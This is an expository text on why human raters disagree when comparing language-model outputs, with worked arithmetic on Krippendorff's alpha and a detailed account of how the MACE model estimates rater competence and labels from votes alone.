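Some values are low because raters gave almost every item the same label. In another part of *PairPref*, one rater accepted all 200 pairs as well constructed and the other accepted 199, and kappa was exactly zero. Pham and colleagues had three raters judge whether 30 stories fitted their prompts. The raters answered yes 92 percent of the time, and kappa was 0.04. The low alpha in the persuasion result, however, reflects real disagreement. Those raters had to pick one of two arguments, and their raw agreement was 0.56. If both labels were equally common, alpha would be about 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. That is almost exactly the reported value, so the labels must have been about equally common.

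### A catalogue of reasons from 2024

Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to find out why people disagree about model outputs. They selected items from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters picked different winners, excluding those where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. This left 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. They read 100 of these items from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement. An item can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

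| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |
| One output refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both outputs refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
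| Factual errors or broken text | 14% | 24% |

One study found that factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements, and concluded that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than error.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method favours it. The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts. Two outputs almost always differ in length, so a reader can attribute a disagreement to verbosity even when a rater clicked at random. To check whether they agreed about the causes, three of the researchers labelled 50 further items from each dataset, and their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62. The researchers also excluded items with only ties and slight preferences, which left fewer cases in which the outputs were about equally good, a possibility that none of the ten causes covers.

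*Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement more broadly, into the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic from random variation. The second distinction matters more when combining votes, because collecting more votes averages out random variation but not systematic variation.

### Outputs of nearly equal quality

If every rater picks the better of two outputs with probability p, two raters agree when both pick it or both miss it, so raw agreement is p² + (1 − p)². With balanced labels, alpha is twice the raw agreement minus one, or (2p − 1)². On the Bradley-Terry curve, a score difference of one point gives p = 0.73 and an alpha of 0.21. Alpha rises to 0.58 at two points and 0.82 at three. Careful raters who have the same preferences can therefore have a low alpha if most of the pairs they compare are close in quality.

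Song and colleagues saw this pattern in their dementia-care comparisons. Their own model was much better than a small untrained one, and kappa on those pairs was 0.78. Kappa was 0.43 on the pairs comparing their model with GPT-5.4, a much closer competitor.

When two answers are close in quality, raters also disagree about whether either one wins. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63 percent of the disagreements were between a tie and a vote for one of the answers. When two raters both picked a side, their kappa averaged 0.68. Much of the disagreement behind that study's alpha of 0.47 therefore comes from raters who have different thresholds for calling a tie but may well lean toward the same answer.

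Bamberger and colleagues tested directly whether raters agree less when two arguments are closely matched, and found no such effect. They sorted their 50 pairs by the gap between an automated judge's scores for the two arguments. Alpha was 0.16 for small gaps, 0.03 for medium gaps and 0.16 for large ones. The most likely explanation is that people did not notice the differences the judge scored. Length alone accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in the judge's scores for this topic, so a large gap may often have meant that one argument was long and the other short.

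The attention checks support this reading. Each participant also saw two pairs in which a top-ranked argument faced a deliberately ruined one, and 94 percent chose correctly both times. At that accuracy, two participants would agree on such a pair at least 89 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent on the real pairs.

On average, 65 percent of raters chose the more popular argument in each real pair. With about 58 votes per pair, random voting would produce an average majority of about 55 percent, so raters probably leaned slightly towards one argument in most pairs.

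### Vague criteria

"More persuasive" could mean more likely to change the rater's own mind, more likely to change most people's minds, or better argued. Bamberger and colleagues distinguish an argument's effect on its readers from people's preferences among argumentative texts, and their question measured preferences. A rater who already supports a plastics ban can't easily report whether an argument would have won them over, so they have to answer a different question.

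Raters can still disagree when given a longer definition. Eshuijs and colleagues gave their raters a list of 13 kinds of manipulative behaviour with a short description of each, then asked which of three answers was the most manipulative and which the least. Alpha for the ranking was 0.20. When they dropped four categories in which the intended contrast was weak or missing, alpha rose only to 0.23, a change well within the margin of error.

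The same raters scored each answer for correctness, which sounds more objective than manipulativeness, but alpha was lower, at 0.12. The instructions may partly explain this, because they defined correctness as how well the answer addressed the question, with relevance, helpfulness and accuracy considered together. Raters could reasonably give an accurate but unhelpful answer a high or a low score.

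The *PairPref* raters, by contrast, answered a narrow yes-or-no question about whether a preference applied to a situation, and they disagreed on only 3 of 400 situations. The comparison isn't a fair test of the question's wording, because the situations may also have been easier to judge than an argument or a story. Still, the result shows that people can agree almost perfectly about material written for language models.

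If vague criteria lower agreement, raters who vote for the same reason should agree more often. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters gave a reason for every vote, choosing from "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". The link between reasons and agreement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). A label like "more helpful" is vague enough to cover quite different reasons.

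### Inattention

If a share g of the votes are blind guesses and the rest are correct, alpha is (1 − g)². Inattention alone could therefore produce an alpha of 0.5 if 29 percent of votes were guesses. To produce the persuasion study's alpha of 0.118, about 66 percent would have to be guesses.

That much guessing seems unlikely given the attention checks. Someone who guessed throughout would have a one-in-four chance of passing both checks, yet 94 percent of participants passed, and Bamberger and colleagues removed the rest before calculating alpha. But the checks were easy enough that someone could spot a ruined argument while skimming and then guess on the real pairs. Participants took an average of 13.5 minutes for 12 pairs, or a little over a minute per pair, so some may have skimmed.

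Careless votes can make up a sizeable part of the raw data in other studies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked people which of two answers they would rather receive, discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In *What Proves You Wrong*, no single rater seems to have caused the low alpha, though all of them might have been a little careless. When the researchers left out each rater in turn, the majority's agreement with an automated judge on clear-cut cases stayed at about 87 percent.

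In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, which fits the idea that care improves agreement. But raters who went back and forth between the two outputs at least twice were more likely to disagree. Inattentive people don't usually do that, so these raters were probably trying hard to settle a close call. This suggests that some disagreement comes from conscientious raters.

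Organisers should be wary of treating disagreement as a sign of carelessness. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* started with six raters and dropped one who agreed with the other five less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56). That rater may have been careless or had different standards. Either way, removing the rater who agrees least tends to raise alpha, so the paper's 0.47 probably overstates agreement a little.

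### The order and length of the outputs

If each rater sees the outputs in a fresh random order, votes that follow position have the same effect as random guesses. If habit alone explained the 1.78-to-1 preference for the second output that Jha found in MultiPref, position would have decided about 28 percent of the votes, and alpha could not have exceeded 0.52 even with perfect agreement on everything else. This estimate is an upper limit on the effect of habit, which may explain only part of the imbalance.

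Other studies of human raters have found that order has little effect. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, raters were about equally likely to choose the first or the second output (p = 0.59). *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed people some pairs again with the order reversed, and their ratings hardly changed. But they were rating how similar two texts were, and there is less reason to expect order to affect that than a choice between the texts.

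Length lowers agreement only when raters want different amounts of text. If they all like long answers, they choose the same output and alpha goes up. Differing preferences about length were the most common cause of disagreement in the catalogue by Zhang and colleagues. In one of their examples, a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words on factors to consider and the other wrote 53. Raters tend to favour longer answers, but enough of them prefer shorter ones to cause frequent disagreement.

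### Different weights on the same qualities

Two raters can agree about every quality of two outputs and still prefer different ones because they weight the qualities differently. Suppose they both give output A 8 points for fluency and 5 for calming the patient, and output B 6 and 8. If the first rater bases 70 percent of the verdict on fluency and the rest on calming the patient, A wins by 7.1 to 6.6. If the second rater bases only 30 percent on fluency, B wins by 7.4 to 5.9.

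Song and colleagues found different priorities in their raters' comments on close match-ups. Some raters cared more about fluent, natural conversation, and others about de-escalation, treating the patient as a person and making safe progress with the care task. These differences matter most when two good replies have different strengths, and not at all when one reply is better in every respect. This helps explain why kappa was so much higher against the small model.

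If raters disagree because they weight qualities differently, then raters who also judge each quality separately, as in MultiPref, should agree on the qualities but disagree on which output is better overall. Pham and colleagues found little sign of this in the stories they tested, where the overall alpha of 0.73 was near the top of the range for the separate criteria. It's hard to conclude much from three raters and 20 pairs.

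### Stable differences in taste

Raters sometimes disagree because they like different things. One prompt in the catalogue by Zhang and colleagues asks for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and both models wrote passable nonsense verse. No extra instructions or closer reading would settle which recipe is better. Disagreements about refusals can be similar. Some people want a model to explain how to discipline a pet physically within acceptable limits, and others want it to say that physical discipline is never acceptable.

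The best evidence of whether a preference is stable comes from asking the same person twice, because a passing preference and a lasting one can produce the same vote. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were the least consistent, and the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test their models.

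Self-agreement of 68 percent is what we would expect if people chose the answer they usually prefer 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If all raters had identical tastes and changed their answers as often as these ten, two different raters would also match 68 percent of the time, and alpha would be about 0.36. This evidence suggests that alpha can be well below 0.5 even when people's tastes don't differ. But the sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons are independent, which is a generous assumption, the margin of error runs from about 57 to 79 percent, which corresponds to an alpha between 0.15 and 0.57.

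Raters were more consistent over time in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. When they rated a pair again after a substantial delay, their rating on a five-point scale moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the kind of similarity. Two different raters were at least two points apart in 16 to 22 percent of comparisons, which alone makes the average difference between raters at least 0.32 to 0.44 points. The raters therefore seem to have differed more from each other than from their own earlier ratings, as people with stable personal standards would.

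Asking a rater to judge the same item twice means paying for an extra vote. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a cheaper consistency check that uses ordinary votes. If a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 and output 2 to output 3, but output 3 to output 1, the votes are inconsistent. The rater may have been careless or may have switched criteria, for example by judging the first two pairs on grammar and the third on fluency. The check only works for datasets with at least three outputs per prompt.

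### Three situations with the same alpha

Errors, coin flips and opposite tastes can all produce an alpha of 0.5, but other features of the votes can help tell them apart. The table below compares three imaginary groups of raters who choose between two outputs, with no ties allowed. The organiser picks new raters at random for each item and randomises the order of the outputs.

In the first group, each rater picks the better output 85.4 percent of the time and makes errors independently of the others. In the second, all raters agree on half the items and each picks at random on the rest. In the third, no rater makes mistakes, but 85.4 percent of them always prefer the longer output and the other 14.6 percent always prefer the shorter one.

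| | Raters who make errors | Half clear, half coin flips | Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Alpha | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three votes: unanimous | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Five votes: unanimous | 45.3% | 53.1% | 45.3% |
| Five votes: four to one | 39.1% | 15.6% | 39.1% |
| Five votes: three to two | 15.6% | 31.3% | 15.6% |
| Same rater, same item again | 75% match | 75% match | 100% match |
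| Two raters compared over many items | Every pair matches on 75% | Every pair matches on 75% | 75% of pairs always match, 25% never do |

Three votes per item aren't enough to tell any of these groups apart. When an item splits two to one, only one of its three pairs of votes matches, so 75 percent raw agreement always means that 62.5 percent of items are unanimous, whatever causes the disagreement on the rest.

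Five votes per item make it possible to tell whether raters are making independent errors or guessing at random on some items. If their errors are independent, most split items divide four to one. If they guess on half the items, three-to-two splits are twice as common as four-to-one splits. The share of unanimous items differs by only about eight percentage points between the two cases, so the pattern among split items distinguishes them better.

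If different people judge each item, an analyst can't tell the group with errors from the two camps, however many votes each item gets. In both cases, each vote has an 85.4 percent chance of going to the more popular output, independently of the other votes on that item, so the vote splits have the same distribution. To tell the cases apart, the analyst needs to know who cast each vote. A rater who makes random errors will change some answers when shown the same items again, while a member of either camp will repeat them all. The analyst can also compare raters with each other, because two members of opposite camps disagree on every item.

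The second method needs raters who share enough items. Bamberger and colleagues divided their 50 pairs into overlapping sets of ten, and about 29 people judged each set. Two people with completely opposite tastes would match on none of their ten pairs, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if both chose at random. Milder differences would be hard to detect, since two people who match half the time in the long run could easily match on three to seven of the ten.

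Raters who vote on the same item twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, so organisers should leave a gap of days between votes. Consistent votes can also come from a rater who misunderstood the criterion both times, which only a comment or a conversation is likely to reveal. Distinguishing taste from error is still worth some expense, because a model that weights raters by estimated competence could give too little weight to raters whose taste is in the minority.

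Disagreement usually has several causes, and asking raters to judge the same items again helps measure how much each contributes. Suppose different raters match on 75 percent of balanced items, which gives an alpha of 0.5, while the same rater matches an earlier vote on 90 percent. The same formula applied to the repeated votes gives 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Alpha is 0.5 below perfect agreement, and 0.2 of that gap comes from people changing their own answers, through inattention or indecision. The other 0.3 comes from lasting differences between people.

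## How does MACE estimate whom to trust without correct answers?

Careless raters' votes should count for less, but an organiser without an answer key can't tell who is careless, so can't be sure of the answers. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) proposed Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, a model that estimates the answers and the raters' reliability together, using only the votes. They designed it to handle workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who clicked at random, or always chose the first label, to earn money faster. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) describes MACE as possibly the model of this kind that researchers have applied most widely to language data.

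MACE relies on careful raters tending to agree with each other because they are responding to the same texts, while raters who guess agree with others only by chance.

### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose every item has a true label, A or B, and the two are equally common. A rater reports the true label with probability θ, the rater's competence, and otherwise tosses a coin. Half of the coin tosses are right, so the rater is correct with probability (1 + θ)/2. Two raters match when both are right or both are wrong:

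P(match) = (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)/4 + (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)/4 = (1 + θ₁θ₂)/2.

The product of two raters' competences is therefore 2P − 1, where P is how often they match. Suppose three raters, Dana, Emil and Farah, judge the same 400 items:

| Pair | Matching votes | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| Dana and Emil | 86% | 0.72 |
| Dana and Farah | 72.5% | 0.45 |
| Emil and Farah | 70% | 0.40 |

Multiplying the two products that involve Dana and dividing by the third gives the square of Dana's competence: 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81. Dana's competence is therefore 0.9, Emil's is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and Farah's is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. These are the only values that fit, and calculating them doesn't require knowing any correct answers.

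Two raters aren't enough to estimate competence. If Dana and Emil were the only raters, their 86 percent agreement would fit competences of 0.9 and 0.8, but also 1 and 0.72, or 0.85 each. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that estimating competence requires at least three raters who do something other than guess. They also note that raters would match just as often if each were wrong exactly as often as they are now right. The analyst therefore has to assume that raters are better than chance on average, and MACE makes this assumption by not allowing competences below zero.

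With balanced labels and a large sample, Krippendorff's alpha is also 2P − 1, with P averaged over all pairs of raters. Alpha is therefore the average product of two raters' competences, which here is (0.72 + 0.45 + 0.40)/3 = 0.52. If all raters have the same competence θ, alpha is θ². An alpha of 0.5 then corresponds to a competence of 0.71, and the 0.118 that Bamberger and colleagues found for persuasiveness corresponds to 0.34. Averaging removes the differences between pairs, which MACE uses to tell the raters apart.

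Anthropologists worked out the same reasoning much earlier. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to know which members of a community knew most about a subject, such as diseases, when the anthropologist didn't know the answers. With L possible answers, their formula for the chance that two people with competences θ₁ and θ₂ give the same answer is θ₁θ₂ + (1 − θ₁θ₂)/L. They tested it on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions about general knowledge. Competences calculated from the matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key. They then recovered 37 of the 40 answers from the responses of only four students, two of the better ones and two of the worse ones.

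General knowledge questions do have correct answers, though, so this success doesn't show that the method works for preferences.

### The model

In MACE, guesses need not be coin tosses. Each rater has a guessing pattern, ξ, which gives the probability of each label when that rater guesses. Hovy and colleagues describe the votes as the result of three steps:

1. Each item gets a true label, drawn at random, with every label equally likely.
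2. With probability θ, the rater knows the true label and reports it.
3. Otherwise the rater picks a label from ξ, regardless of what the item is.

Someone who always clicks on the left output has a θ of 0 and a ξ of 1 for "left". If the true label of an item is t, rater j votes for label a with probability

P(a | t) = θ_j × [a = t] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a),

where the bracket is 1 if the vote matches the true label and 0 if it doesn't. A guess can be right by luck, but a rater who isn't guessing is never wrong. Hovy and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. They accepted it to keep the number of parameters small, because a model with many parameters can fit coincidences in the votes.

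The likelihood is the probability of all the observed votes, given particular values of θ and ξ. Since nobody knows the true labels, the formula adds up the possibilities for each item and then multiplies across items:

Likelihood = Π_i Σ_t (1/K) × Π_j P(a_ij | t),

where K is the number of labels, a_ij is rater j's vote on item i, and the last product covers only the raters who voted on that item. Missing votes therefore cause no difficulty. MACE looks for the θ and ξ that make this number as large as possible.

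Guessing patterns complicate the three-rater calculation, because two raters who both favour the left side will match more often than their competences imply. The analyst can correct for this by using covariance instead of matches. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the covariance of two raters' votes is still θ₁θ₂, whatever their guessing patterns, because covariance subtracts each rater's average vote. The analyst can therefore separate guessing habits from knowledge using only the votes.

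### Expectation maximisation on A/B votes

No simple formula gives the best θ and ξ for many raters with missing votes, so MACE uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters. Here are the votes of Dana, Emil and Farah again, sorted by who disagreed:

| Votes | Items | Final probability of the majority's label |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 257 | 99.8% |
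| Farah disagrees | 87 | 98.3% |
| Emil disagrees | 33 | 86.4% |
| Dana disagrees | 23 | 58.7% |

Suppose the algorithm starts by assuming that each rater has a competence of 0.5 and otherwise guesses by coin toss. Each rater would then be correct 75 percent of the time. For an item with two votes for A and one for B, the votes have probability 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.141 if the true label is A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.047 if it is B. The probability of A is therefore 0.141/(0.141 + 0.047), or 75 percent. For a unanimous item, the same calculation gives 96.4 percent.

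The algorithm next estimates how likely each vote is to come from knowledge. A vote that differs from the true label must be a guess. A vote that matches it was knowledge with probability

θ/(θ + (1 − θ)ξ),

where ξ is the rater's chance of guessing that label. At the starting values this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. But the algorithm only has a probability for the true label, so it multiplies the two. A vote with the majority on a split item was knowledge with probability 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5, a dissenting vote with probability 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.17, and a vote on a unanimous item with probability 0.64.

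A rater's new θ is the average of the knowledge probabilities over all their votes. The new ξ for each label is that label's share of the votes that were probably guesses. Dana voted on 257 unanimous items, was in the majority on 120 split ones and dissented on 23, so Dana's new θ is (257 × 0.643 + 120 × 0.5 + 23 × 0.167)/400 = 0.57. Emil's is 0.56 and Farah's is 0.52.

The algorithm then recalculates the labels with these competences. Dana's votes now count for slightly more than Farah's, which moves the labels towards Dana's votes and raises Dana's estimated competence again. After five rounds the estimates are 0.79, 0.75 and 0.53, and with more rounds they settle at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. This feedback can turn small differences in agreement into large differences in weight. It can also reinforce the weight of a group of raters who agree for a bad reason.

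### From competence to the weight of a vote

Once the competences are known, each vote changes the odds between A and B by a fixed factor. With coin-toss guessing, a rater votes for the true label with probability (1 + θ)/2 and for the other with probability (1 − θ)/2, so a vote for A multiplies the odds of A by (1 + θ)/(1 − θ). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the weight of a vote is

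w = ln((1 + θ)/(1 − θ)).

| Competence | Factor on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 2.94 |

The rule chooses the label with the larger total weight. Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided the competences are correct, the labels are balanced and the raters make errors independently.

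A weighted vote can overturn a majority. If two raters with competence 0.3 choose A and one with competence 0.8 chooses B, the odds of B are 9/(1.86 × 1.86) = 2.6, which is a probability of 0.72.

However, MACE overrules the majority only when the gap in competence is large. Dana is the most competent of the three raters in the earlier example, but Dana's weight of 2.94 is less than Emil and Farah's combined 3.30. MACE would therefore return the majority's label on all 400 items, and only its certainty would vary. Dana would need a competence above 0.93 to outvote the other two.

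When guesses aren't coin tosses, a rater's votes for different labels have different weights. In general, a vote for label a has the weight

w(a) = ln(1 + θ/((1 − θ)ξ(a))).

A rater's vote for a label counts more if the rater rarely picks that label when guessing. A rater with competence 0.2 who chooses "left" in 95 percent of guesses votes "left" on about 86 percent of all items. This rater's vote for "left" multiplies the odds of "left" by only 1.26, because it is usually a guess. A vote for "right" multiplies the odds of "right" by 6, as much as a vote from a rater with competence 0.71 who guesses by coin toss. A majority vote would count both votes equally, and excluding the rater would also lose the informative votes for "right".

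### Restarts, priors and variational Bayes

EM improves the likelihood in every round until it can't improve it further, but the solution it reaches may be better only than those nearby. To reduce this risk, Hovy and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points, with 50 rounds each, and kept the result with the highest likelihood. They also added a small constant, 0.1 divided by the number of labels, to the counts in each update, which prevents probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Without such a limit, a rater with an estimated competence of 1 would have infinite weight and decide every item alone.

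Hovy and colleagues found that plain EM tended to spread the competences out evenly, although most raters in their data were good. They therefore added a prior, which is an assumption, made before looking at the votes, about how competences are distributed. They chose the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is high at both ends and low in the middle. It assumes that raters tend either to try or not to care, and that few try only a little. It puts 41 percent of raters below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13 percent between 0.4 and 0.6.

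This is a reasonable description of workers who label parts of speech. It fits comparisons of model outputs less well, because even a conscientious rater will have a middling θ if many of the pairs are nearly equal. The prior hardly matters when each rater has cast hundreds of votes, but with ten or twenty it can push the estimate of such a rater's θ towards one extreme.

MACE places a second prior, a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 10, on the guessing patterns. This is roughly like adding ten imaginary guesses for each label. A rater with 20 real guesses, all of them "left", gets a ξ of about (20 + 10)/(20 + 20) = 0.75 for "left" instead of 1. A strong habit like the one in the example above therefore shows up clearly in the estimates only after many votes.

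To use the priors, Hovy and colleagues replaced plain EM with variational Bayes, which treats each θ as a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. The rounds are the same, but the update changes. If a rater has k votes that were probably knowledge and g that were probably guesses, plain EM sets θ to k/(k + g). Variational Bayes uses

exp(ψ(k + 0.5))/exp(ψ(k + g + 1))

for knowledge, and the same expression with g in place of k in the numerator for guessing. Here ψ is the digamma function, and exp(ψ(x)) is close to x − 0.5 unless x is small. With k = 7 and g = 3, plain EM gives 0.70 and 0.30, while variational Bayes gives 0.67 and 0.29. The two no longer add up to 1, and the shortfall shrinks as the rater casts more votes. On three datasets with known answers, the resulting competences had correlations of at least 0.9 with the raters' true accuracy.

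No estimation method can make up for unreliable raters. Bonald and Combes show that, in the hardest cases, the number of items needed for a given precision grows at least as fast as the inverse fourth power of the raters' competence. If the raters are equally competent, this equals the inverse square of alpha, so a task with an alpha of 0.118 may need about 18 times as many items as one with an alpha of 0.5. Halving the share of items each rater votes on also quadruples the number of items needed.

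### Entropy thresholds and control items

MACE gives each possible label of an item a probability q. The item's entropy, −Σ q ln q summed over the labels, measures how uncertain the label is. With two labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label is certain, to 0.69, when both are equally likely. In the three-rater example, it is 0.01 for unanimous items and 0.68 for the 23 items on which Dana disagrees.

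Users can set a threshold to leave out the most uncertain items. A threshold of 0.9 keeps the 90 percent with the lowest entropy. Hovy and colleagues chose a percentage because typical entropies depend on the number of raters and labels, so a fixed cut-off is hard to choose. The drawback is that a threshold of 0.9 removes a tenth of the items however much the raters agreed. In preference data, it will also remove the items on which opinion is most evenly split, which a study of taste may need.

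Entropy can be low even when raters disagree. If 50 raters with competence 0.5 vote 30 to 20 for A, the odds of A are 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000 to one. The probability describes how likely A is to be the true label under the model, assuming there is one. It doesn't measure the share of raters who prefer A, which is 60 percent.

Organisers who know the answers to some items can supply them as controls. MACE then fixes those labels instead of estimating them, and uses raters' votes on them as direct evidence about θ and ξ. Organisers usually exclude raters who fail too many controls, whereas MACE lowers their weight gradually. A few controls can also help the algorithm avoid a wrong solution, and they allow it to estimate competence with only two raters per item.

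When raters compare outputs, only pairs in which one output is clearly better make fair controls. In the persuasion study by Bamberger and colleagues, 94 percent of participants passed both attention checks, which implies a competence of about 0.94 on those pairs, compared with about 0.34 on the real pairs. Controls this easy would make every rater look much more competent than they are on the real pairs.

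### How to code sides and ties

If all raters of an item see the outputs in the same order, the analyst can use "left" and "right" as labels, and ξ will capture a rater's habit of favouring one side. If each rater sees a separate random order, the labels have to refer to the texts instead. MACE will then correctly give a low competence to someone who almost always clicks on the left, but ξ can't capture the habit, so MACE can't give extra weight to that rater's occasional vote for the right-hand output.

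When raters compare two models, using the models' names as labels conflicts with MACE's assumption that all labels are equally common. If model A wins 90 percent of the items, MACE may attribute some of the shared votes for A to a shared habit of guessing A, and so underestimate the raters' reliability. Tossing a coin for each item to decide which output is labelled "first" and which "second", as for alpha, avoids this problem.

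Coding votes by model name is worse when there are several models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* compared six models and coded each vote as the preferred model or a tie. If an analyst gave MACE votes coded by model name, MACE would treat all six models as possible answers to every item, although only two appear in each pair. Two people who choose between two outputs by coin toss agree half the time. With six labels and no ties, guessers should agree only a sixth of the time, so the coin tossers would seem to have a competence of about 0.63. The same coding tends to raise alpha, because votes drawn from different items often name models that were never compared with each other.

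Ties need a third label, and MACE assumes by default that a third of all items are true ties. One vote for a tie can then outweigh two votes for an output. Suppose three raters each have competence 0.6, choose "tie" in only 4 percent of their guesses, and split the other guesses evenly between the two outputs. If two vote for the first output and one votes for a tie, the tie wins with a probability of 0.68, because a label that raters rarely guess gets more weight. If the analyst instead specifies that 10 percent of items are ties, the first output wins with a probability of 0.64. Anyone who allows ties should set the assumed proportion of each label deliberately, or drop the ties and accept the loss of information.

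MACE has been used on a large set of comparisons with ties. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected five votes on each of 16,927 pairs of arguments from online debates. Workers could choose the first argument, the second, or "equally convincing", and Habernal and Gurevych kept the 95 percent of pairs with the lowest entropy. About 3,900 people voted, roughly 22 times each on average, which is little evidence for estimating one person's competence. Habernal and Gurevych didn't exclude anyone on the competence score alone. Every vote came with a written reason, and they read the reasons of low-scoring workers with special care before rejecting 1,161 votes for faults such as copied text or obvious nonsense. They also found that people judged which argument was better more consistently than they judged whether two were equal.

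The standard MACE model is poorly suited to graded ballots because it treats labels as unordered, as nominal alpha does. An analyst who only needs a winner should merge the grades before running the model.

### What the assumptions rule out

**Differences in difficulty.** MACE gives each rater one competence value for all items, so a rater who happens to get many close calls will look worse than an equally good one who gets clear cases. Hovy and colleagues left difficulty out because it would have added more parameters than competence did, and their results were about as good as those of a model that included it. Romney and colleagues made the same simplification and found in simulations that it did little harm overall, but they warned against relying on the inferred answer to any single question. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) presents a model that estimates item difficulty, and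 mentions comparisons of language-model outputs as one use.

**Raters who systematically disagree.** A rater who picks the wrong label 90 percent of the time is informative, since an analyst could reverse the votes. Bonald and Combes allow for this with negative competences. In MACE the lowest competence is 0, so the model treats such a rater as someone who guesses and gives their votes no weight. In the earlier example of two camps, MACE will give the large majority who always prefer the longer output competences near 1 and the rest competences near 0, though nobody made a mistake. Romney and colleagues knew that their model was sensitive to such raters and wrote that preferences would need a different kind of model.

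MACE assumes that raters make errors independently, so it treats agreement beyond chance as a sign of knowledge. Suppose two raters always choose the longer output, and a third reads carefully and matches them 60 percent of the time. The products of competences for the three pairs are 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first two raters get a competence of 1 and the careful reader gets 0.2. These estimates are the same whether or not longer outputs are better. Most of the students in the general knowledge test shared the false belief that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, and the method returned that answer even with 41 people.

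Romney and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the model suits the data. The analyst makes a table of how often each pair of raters agrees, corrected for guessing, and runs a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that could explain the table. If competence alone explains the agreement, the largest factor should be several times the size of the next, and every rater should have a positive value on it. For the students, the largest factor was 13.95 and the second was 2.71.

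The model passed this check less reliably in fieldwork. When Guatemalan informants classified diseases as contagious or not, their answers had an average correlation of 0.69 and the model fitted well. When informants classified diseases as "hot" or "cold", a traditional distinction in Latin American medicine, the average was 0.13 and no single factor stood out. Romney and colleagues concluded that the model probably doesn't apply if the average correlation is much below 0.3. With balanced A/B votes, this correlation is about the same as alpha, so several of the subjective criteria in the previous section are below that level. The check can't detect an error that all raters share, because a shared error also produces a single factor.

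### The current software

The original program was written in Java. The current version, 0.5, is a Python port in the *MACE* repository of the paper's first author, dirkhovy. It requires Python 3.14 or later and, according to the repository, is research software that is not actively maintained. The input is a table with one row per item and one column per rater, where missing votes are left as empty cells. The program returns the most likely label for each item and a competence for each rater, plus the entropies on request. Users can also supply control items, a threshold and the expected share of each label.

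By default, the program uses variational Bayes with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, 50 rounds and 10 restarts, while the paper uses 100 restarts. More restarts only take more computing time, so it makes sense to raise the number and check that the competences stay the same. In the code, the variable "thetas" holds the guessing patterns (ξ in the paper), not the competences.

The distribution output lists the probability of every label instead of only the most likely one. The repository recommends using it with a prior that favours reliable raters when several answers can be correct. This is doubtful advice for preference data. The distribution shows how certain the model is, as in the example with 30 votes against 20, and a higher competence makes each vote count for more, so the result would be even further from the 60 percent of people who prefer A. An analyst who wants to know how opinion divides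 should report the vote shares.

The continuous mode handles numbers, such as ratings from −2 for "clearly second" to 2 for "clearly first". It estimates competences as before, then returns the competence-weighted average of the ratings. If Dana, Emil and Farah give ratings of 2, 1 and −1, the weighted average is (0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.95, and the unweighted average is 0.67. The weights are the competences themselves, not their logarithmic form, so a very good rater dominates less than in the standard mode. There is no mention in the repository of a distance measure for estimating competences, so a rater who is always one point away from the others may get no higher a competence estimate than one who is far off.

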